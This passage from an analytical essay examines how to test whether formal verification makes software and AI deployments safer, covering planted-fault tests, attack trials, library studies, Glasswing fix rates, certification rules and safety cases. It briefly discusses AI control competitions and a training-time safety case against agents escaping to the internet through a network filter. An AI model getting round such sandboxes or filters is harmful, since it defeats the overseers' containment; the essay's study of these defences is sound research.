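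The researchers should count a fault as caught only if they find a counterexample or prove that the altered program violates the specification. A failed proof isn't enough, because proofs depend on details of the code, and small changes often break them even when the program remains correct. The researchers should also include some harmless changes, which a good specification would allow.

The rule of three can be used to estimate how many planted faults a test needs. A specification that caught all of 30 planted faults could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, and catching all of 300 would lower that bound to 1%. This assumes that the faults are independent, which is often wrong. According to Help Net Security, 17 of the 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's benchmark come from two projects. An AI system that understands one project well might catch most of that project's bugs together.

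Old bugs are also risky test material, because newer models had memorized most of the older ones in Anthropic's set, though at most one of the 11 that became public after 2024. A model that has memorized a bug can write a specification that excludes it without understanding the program. Bugs that appeared after the model's training, or new ones, would be better.

Simply asking a model what it remembers isn't a reliable check. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three of the real bugs, but it claimed to recall invented ones about as often. Researchers therefore need to ask about invented bugs too, for comparison.

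### Attacking matched systems

In HACMS, the engineers did much more than add proofs when they rebuilt the vehicles. A fairer trial would give two teams the same starting design and equal budgets. One team would spend its money on proofs, and the other on code review, testing and AI bug hunting. Both would have to deliver the same features.

The organizers would then randomly assign attackers to a version and record whether they got in, how long it took and which part they broke. If attackers succeeded against the ordinary version 60% of the time and the verified one 20% of the time, about 23 attempts on each would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The attempts would have to be independent, so using 23 copies of the same AI agent would not be enough, because they would probably try many of the same things.

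*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes a simpler demonstration, in which an adversary with specified capabilities can't push a system into a specified unsafe state. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show what the proof added unless the adversary could also attack an unverified version of the system.

Competitions could supply the attackers. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests something similar for AI control, with thousands of people attacking and thousands defending at events like the hacker conference DEF CON. Goldhaber adds that this could fail if competitors don't have access to the most advanced models, the organizers don't collect good data, or conditions differ too much from those inside AI companies.

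*AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for expert attack exercises of this kind second in cost-effectiveness among all its priorities. Irregular, which helped lead that agenda, sells such exercises and says it could profit from the recommendation. Still, common rules would make it much easier to compare exercises.

### Following libraries for years

Attack trials last weeks, so they can't show what happens as software changes and new kinds of attack appear. Researchers would have to follow verified libraries and similar unverified ones for years to find out.

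Suppose that people find a serious flaw in 30% of ordinary libraries in a given year, and that verification might reduce this to 15%. To detect the difference with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 121$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.30, $p_2$ is 0.15, and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. Smaller or rarer effects need far more libraries:

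| Libraries with a serious flaw in a year | Libraries needed per group |
|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 15% | 121 |
| Falls from 30% to 25% | 1,251 |
| Falls from 3% to 1.5% | 1,534 |

Anthropic and Theorem have already proved properties of 123 libraries, but that is probably too few for one group. It would be just enough if the proofs cut the share of libraries with a serious flaw from 30% to 15%. If flaws occur at random, the proofs would have to remove about 54% of all serious flaws to do that. If memory errors account for 70% of serious flaws, the proofs would have to prevent more than three-quarters of the memory errors. They would probably prevent fewer, because each proof covers only the code that one fuzz test can reach. If they prevented half, the share of libraries with a serious flaw would fall only to about 21%, and each group would need around 340 libraries.

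Verification can also lead to improvements that the final theorem doesn't cover. РБК-Украина reports that one of the bugs Claude found let users get around a limit on loading files. This is a logic error, which a program can have without crashing.

#### Easy targets

Simply comparing the 123 libraries with others would be misleading. Claude built its specifications from existing fuzz tests, so the verified libraries already had such tests, and their developers may have been more careful than most. At a minimum, the comparison libraries should also have fuzz tests and be of similar size, age and popularity.

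Researchers could get better evidence by recruiting 242 libraries and choosing half at random for verification. They should keep every library in its original group, even if the proof fails. Proofs are most likely to fail for complicated or faulty code, so leaving those libraries out would make the verified group look better than it was.

A third group would help show whether proofs are worth their cost. Its libraries would get an AI bug search with the same budget as the proofs, and fixes for any bugs found. If this group did as well as the verified one, most of the benefit of verification would have come from fixing bugs, which developers could do without proofs.

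#### Unequal scrutiny

The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look as well as how many flaws exist. Suppose half of ordinary libraries and half of verified libraries contain a serious flaw. If researchers find 60% of the flaws in ordinary libraries but only 30% of those in verified ones, perhaps because they assume there is little to find, a study that counts reported flaws will find rates of 30% and 15%. The study would show the difference it was designed to detect even though verification had no effect.

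The bias can also work the other way, because a bug in verified code is more newsworthy. Symbolic Software reported more bugs in Cryspen's libraries only 12 days after publishing the first five. These reports are weak evidence about whether Cryspen's code is worse than ordinary code unless someone has searched ordinary code equally hard.

Researchers could search every library with the same fixed budget. In Anthropic's tests, each method had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a similar limit would work here. Those tests also found 316 bugs that the researchers hadn't been looking for, all in old versions of four projects. Maintainers had fixed or already knew about 189 of them, so about 40% were new, which suggests that public bug reports can miss many bugs. However, an AI model judged which of the 316 were real, so the count may include mistakes.

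### Introducing verified systems in stages

Even a good study of libraries wouldn't show whether attackers had switched to other methods. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 break-ins a year, 60 through memory errors and 40 through stolen passwords. Verification stops all 60, but the attackers behind half of them then break in with stolen passwords, so the companies still suffer 70 break-ins a year. A study that counted only break-ins through memory errors would show a 100% drop, although total break-ins fell by only 30%.

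Attackers can also switch victims. If verified companies go from 30 break-ins to 15 while unverified companies go from 30 to 45, a comparison of the two groups will show a large benefit, but the total is still 60. Researchers therefore have to count break-ins among everyone the attackers might target.

Introducing verified systems in stages makes this easier. Suppose a country wants to install verified gateways at all its water companies but can equip only one region per quarter. It could choose the order at random, and each quarter researchers would compare the regions that have gateways with those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison could be badly wrong if, for example, a new AI model made every region easier to attack halfway through the year.

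Assigning whole regions helps with attackers who move from one water company to its neighbor, but not with those who switch regions or countries. The national total of break-ins should therefore also fall relative to similar countries before anyone claims that the gateways made the country safer. Because serious break-ins at water companies are rare, the researchers would also need to pay attackers to test each region in the same way every quarter.

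### Sorting new incidents

Researchers could start now, without installing anything, by asking after each serious AI or security incident whether a feasible proof would have prevented it. If the answer were yes for 40 of 100 incidents, the true share of preventable incidents would probably be between 30% and 50%, provided the incidents were a fair sample.

The main danger is hindsight, because after any incident it is easy to write a property that the system violated. Researchers should publish a list of properties each January and classify that year's incidents against it. They should count a proof as feasible only if someone has already proved something similar about a system of similar size and kind. Two people should judge each incident separately, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. OpenAI's September incident with the network filter might have to be a "can't tell" for now.

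Sorting incidents by cause also depends on what organizations disclose. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance. Companies may be more willing to publish an incident caused by an obscure software bug than one caused by a careless employee, which would make proofs look more useful than they are.

Even if proofs could have prevented a high share of incidents, that wouldn't show that they prevent catastrophes. The most serious incidents could be the ones in which an attacker used a password or persuaded someone to help, so researchers should report the most serious incidents separately.

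### Results that would count against verification

It is too easy to explain away a bad result after the fact, for example by saying that the specification was weak or the flaw was in unverified code. Supporters should therefore say in advance which results would change their minds. Reasonable candidates, with thresholds that are open to argument, include:

- Specifications miss more than half of the serious faults that testers plant. Most proofs would then leave out much of what users care about.
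- Attackers break into verified systems as often as into ordinary ones that cost the same.
- Verified libraries have no fewer serious flaws after three years than libraries that received an equally expensive bug hunt.
- Memory errors disappear from a group of companies, but their total losses to attackers don't fall.
- Fewer than 5% of serious AI incidents violate any property on a list published beforehand.
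- Organizations with verified sandboxes give their AI agents more permissions or less supervision, and serious incidents increase.

These results would undermine different claims. If verified libraries did no better than others, the case for proofs as a defense against cyberattacks would be much weaker, but a gatekeeper for a chemical plant might still work. A single bug in unverified code should be only weak evidence against verification, since nobody claimed that the proof covered that code, but the evidence would be strong if such bugs were so common that verified products were no safer overall.

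Neutral people should decide whether each vulnerability broke a proved property, because those who report a flaw and those who maintain the code can disagree too bitterly to judge this well. Symbolic Software, for example, says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith.

Guaranteed safe AI is harder to test because its supporters have made few promises with dates. In early 2025, Goldhaber rejected the charge that it was vaporware, a product that is advertised but never delivered. He agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said that the main paper was less than a year old and that no researcher he knew of had promised a significant project in 2024. That reply was fair at the time, but it gets weaker every year without a demonstration. ARIA cancelled the largest planned demonstration, which makes it more important that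 somebody set a new date.

### Forecasts and bets

The best-specified public bet on guaranteed safe AI is about a mechanical lock. *Provably Safe AI* proposed designing a lock that provably can't be picked, as a project to combine security with mechanical engineering. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but he turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

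Goldhaber bet $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a lock that can't be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone has succeeded.
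- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible has tried to pick them, each gives half of his stake to charity.

The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. A member of the LessWrong forum's team agreed to settle disputes.

If a neutral result is ruled out, Goldhaber breaks even on average with a one in 11 chance of winning, about 9%. By April 2025 he had written that his chance was below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI could speed up progress. Neither man had posted an outcome in their discussion by July 2026.

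If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, we will have learned more about people's priorities than about what proofs can do. An attempt to pick a finished lock would be much more informative, because it would test whether a proof about a physical object holds against skilled attackers and whether the proof's definition of "picking" covers what they try. One participant in the discussion asked whether using an electronic key that sensed pressure and adjusted its own shape would count as picking.

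Omohundro declined to bet on any of the projects. He said that he was arguing that they should happen, not predicting that they would.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The large AI-written proofs of late 2026 fit this forecast, but the forecast is about how widely verification will be used, and wider use would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

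*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a smaller bet on whether the Lean community can catch a bad proof. Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, wager $256 for charity. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator (the tool that checks whether a proof establishes the intended statement), at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and finding the flaw still takes at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean.

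They made the bet after the fake Collatz disproof of July 2026, so the year it covers runs into 2027. The terms slightly favor Thomas, because he would win even if an AI system wrote a false proof, as long as nobody ever found the flaw.

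## Would developers and regulators use the proofs?

Even strong evidence that verified software is safer won't help people who keep using unverified software, as most have so far. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web connections, but A Strange Attractor reports that few people have adopted it, while the unverified OpenSSL remains popular. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are still used mostly in a few safety-critical products. AI is making proofs much cheaper to produce, but their cost is only part of the reason so few people use verified software.

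### Costs that remain when proofs are cheap

Whenever developers change a program, they have to rerun its proof on the new code. If a step fails, either the property still holds and the proof needs repair, or the change has introduced a bug. New features take more work because a person has to decide what each feature should do.

Suppose a library has a new release every 14 days, every release breaks the proof, and AI agents need three days to repair it. If the developers publish each release without waiting for the repair, users who update immediately run unproved code about 21% of the time. If the developers wait, every security fix arrives three days late. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, it would be better to release the fix before repairing the proof.

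Proofs about compiled programs probably break more often than proofs about source code, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions even when the source stays the same. Developers who verify the compiled program to avoid trusting the compiler may therefore have to spend more time maintaining their proofs. A Strange Attractor expects AI to help update proofs, and Ammann wants tools that recheck only the parts a change affects.

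Installing verified software can also take a lot of work. Developers whose applications use OpenSSL would have to rewrite them to switch to miTLS, which offers a different set of functions. Verified code may need another compiler or lack support for some processors. Even the style of the code was an obstacle when Firefox adopted the verified library HACL*. Organizations that run critical infrastructure can be slow to accept urgent security patches, let alone new software. The recent AI projects avoid much of these problems because they prove things about programs that people already use.

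Some verified products do less than their rivals. The version of seL4 that runs on several processor cores at once remains unverified, although nearly all servers have several cores. But verification can make software faster. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that fixing bugs during verification often improved speed, and that proofs gave them the confidence to try optimizations they would otherwise have considered too risky.

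Making proofs easier to produce doesn't shorten the expert review of specifications. If an expert could review 50 lines an hour, the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof would take 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. Ammann's programme is funding tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Experts also can't settle every question in a specification on their own. For example, the people a power company serves should also have a say in how much risk it takes, and Ammann is looking for fair ways to combine their preferences.

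Verifying OpenSSL would benefit everyone who uses it, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost, even with AI making verification less expensive.

### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

In 2026 AI made another security task much cheaper, and the later steps didn't keep up. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to give partner organizations access to its Mythos models, so that they could find flaws in important software. It also searches open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the open-source work as of November 2:

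| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The 1.7% is therefore not the share of real vulnerabilities that maintainers have fixed. Maintainers had fixed 12.4% of the findings reported to them, but some of those findings may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside review.

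Many of the reports were also recent. In September, Garrity counted 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November there were 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Maintainers will probably fix more over time, so it would be fairer to calculate the repair rate separately for each month's reports.

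*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, or 0.57% of the candidates. (Infosecurity Magazine wrongly gives this as less than 0.5%.) The 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic's records, but VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix.

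The trend depends even more on which total is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in two months and called the numbers damning. But Anthropic's wider total rose by 208 over about the same period, to the 421 reported in Garrity's own September article.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither total includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. These fixes could be numerous, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

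The totals also don't show whether users have installed the fixes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that let attackers take over some servers without logging in. The fix changed only four lines of code and reached the main stable versions of Linux in mid-October. On October 31, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their own versions as vulnerable.

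Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. It and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't had the capacity to report. Maintainers are short of time too. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, says serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly. Companies that fixed their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with another Claude tool.

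In October Anthropic began offering unreviewed vulnerability findings to open-source projects that apply for them. It had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Sharing unreviewed findings speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) observes. Anthropic assesses each application and favors established projects that matter for infrastructure and users' security.

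It is unclear how much extra work this creates. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the service and judged only one invalid, although 11 were duplicates. But VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on the other nine.

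Bug reports and patches are only an analogy for proofs, and the comparison may be too pessimistic. A maintainer has to work out whether a reported bug is real, but a checker can confirm a proof for them. A proof about unchanged code also needs no installation, because people who run that version already have whatever protection the theorem describes. In other ways proofs are harder to deal with than patches, because a maintainer has to judge whether the specification is worth having and then keep the proof valid for years.

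The comparison fits best when an attempted proof uncovers a bug that needs fixing, as happened hundreds of times with Claude's proofs about open-source libraries.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proving a system correct could be "the last patch you need". Galois works in formal methods and has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is partly right. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors, including ones that a search for bugs would miss. However, people still have to install the verified version, and most programs keep changing afterwards.

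### Relying on someone else's proof

Suppose a company makes controllers for water plants and sends a regulator a proof that no outside message can crash them. The regulator doesn't trust the company's engineers or the AI system that wrote the proof. To rely on it, she would have to:

1. Run an independent proof checker on the certificate.
2. Read the specification and the assumptions, and decide whether they cover what matters for a water plant.
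3. Calculate a fingerprint of the program in the theorem and compare it with the fingerprint of the program the company ships.
4. Confirm that the controllers in use run that same program, which takes either inspections or a chip that reports its software truthfully.

If the theorem is about source code, the fingerprints won't match, because the shipped program is a compiled version of that code. The company could use a verified compiler such as CompCert so that the theorem also holds for the compiled program. It could also arrange a reproducible build, in which several independent parties compile the same source and get identical files. Identical files show that the company shipped what the source produces, but a bug in the compiler could still make all the copies wrong in the same way.

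A company that doesn't want to show the regulator its code could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a seller can convince an inspector who can't tell red from green that a red ball and a green ball differ, without saying which is red. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the seller would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

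The same idea works for statements about programs. Here the company would have to convince the regulator that:

$$\exists P, \pi:\ h(P) = c \ \land\ \mathrm{Check}(P, \varphi, \pi) = \text{accept}$$

The symbol ∃ means "there exist". $P$ is the company's secret program and $\pi$ is its secret formal proof. The regulator sees only the fingerprint $c$ and the specification $\varphi$. She learns that the program with that fingerprint has a valid proof, and can then check the controllers for that fingerprint.

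This doesn't remove the need to review $\varphi$, and a detailed specification could itself reveal trade secrets. The method may also need too much computation for proofs of millions of lines, since the cryptography has to cover every step of the checker. Proving which AI model wrote a reply already takes a lot of computation, as the FlashProve test showed. Running an ordinary checker inside a protected area of a chip, which signs the result, takes less, but then the regulator has to trust the chip's maker. Ammann says that adapting methods like these to large proofs needs further work.

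### What certification rules give credit for

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs as evidence. Most airborne software follows a standard called DO-178C, and its 2011 supplement DO-333 lets manufacturers use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. By then, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions in A380 software with proofs.

To rely on proofs under DO-333, manufacturers have to use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that their method never confirms a false property, and justify every assumption. If a proof is about source code, they also have to show that the property still holds after compilation. They still have to test the software on the real computer, because a proof about the program alone can't show that the program and computer work together.

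Manufacturers have a good reason to use proofs under this system, because a proof can replace tests they would otherwise pay for. But DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They can do this for a flight computer's software or an AI agent's sandbox, but not for the individual weights of a neural network.

The main AI rules of 2025 give developers no comparable credit for proofs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to explain why a model's risks are acceptable. Neither requires a formal proof or specifies which tests a proof could replace.

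Technical standards may be a more promising way to give such credit. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and presumes that a system meets these requirements if it follows the official standards for them. If a standard accepted proofs, they could therefore help developers show that they comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, already describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness.

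Companies could also put proofs in their safety cases. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for safety case reviews before the release of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, though it doesn't require formal proofs. OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases covers an earlier stage, training, when a model can already do harm if it escapes its environment. Proofs could fit well there, because the software around a training run is much easier to specify than the model.

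Suppose a developer's safety case claims that agents can't reach the internet during training. It might depend on these premises, with invented probabilities that each is false:

| Premise | Evidence | Chance it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The network filter enforces its rules | Formal proof | 0.1% |
| The rules cover every way to the internet | Expert review | 3% |
| The filter in use is the one in the proof | Fingerprint | 1% |
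| No employee will connect an agent to the internet | Training and monitoring | 2% |

The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of these figures, 6.1%. If the developer had tested the filter without a proof, and the first figure were 5%, the total would be 11%. The proof is worth having, but making it perfect would lower the total only to 6.0%. This breakdown shows reviewers that they should spend their time on the filter's rules.

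Ammann thinks an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Without one, proofs will probably spread through safety cases and customers' demands, and liability could help too. In September 2026, according to TNW (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities. This gives them another reason to prevent vulnerabilities, but the Act doesn't require them to use proofs.

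### Could verification do harm?

A proof could increase risk by persuading people to deploy an AI system that they would otherwise have kept out of use. Suppose it lowers the risk of each deployment by a fraction $r$, and its existence multiplies the number of deployments by $k$. The total risk falls only if:

$$k(1-r) < 1$$

If a proof removes 90% of the risk from each use of a system, use could grow almost tenfold before the benefit disappeared. If it removes 10%, an increase of about 11% cancels the benefit. The danger is greatest when a proof removes 10% of the risk but a manager believes it removes 90%.

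Supporters can reply that companies deploy risky AI systems without any proof, and that a list of assumptions is easier to criticize than a general promise of safety. This reply is convincing for a sandbox around agents that a company would run anyway, but less so for a power grid whose operator would not have used AI without the certificate. In that case, a regulator should judge the risk of the whole deployment, not just whether the proof is valid.

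Verification can also draw money and attention away from other safety work. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW reports that the credits will fund patches, patch automation, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits spent on those designs can't be used to fix known flaws.

Whether a proof saves more work than it creates depends on the software. Suppose a proof takes a library's maintainers 20 days to review and another ten days a year to maintain. It would break even after a year if they currently spend 30 days a year on the errors it would prevent, but never if they spend only five. Busy libraries with a long history of memory errors are therefore better candidates than small ones that rarely have them, and maintainers with a backlog of serious reports should probably deal with those first.

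Training AI systems to write proofs could also create risk by making them more capable in general. Proof checkers make such training easy to scale. The skills it teaches may also help with attacks, since proving a program safe and breaking it both involve looking for cases its programmers missed.

AI systems already find such cases cheaply. Hackaday reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on Linux and produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, for about $1.2 million. Hackaday doesn't attribute this to training on proofs, but the result shows how much damage a modest improvement in these skills could do.

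The best reply is that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on mathematics and code anyway. ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work partly because it expected commercial models to have the abilities it wanted. Safety researchers who use existing models to write proofs therefore add little to this risk.

The reply is weaker for people who build new training methods and tests for AI provers. Galois plans benchmarks that would show where models need "intermediate training signals", and any AI company could use these benchmarks to make its models more capable. Funders who worry about this could instead pay people to review specifications and maintain proofs. That work would add less to models' capabilities, and few others have much reason to fund it.
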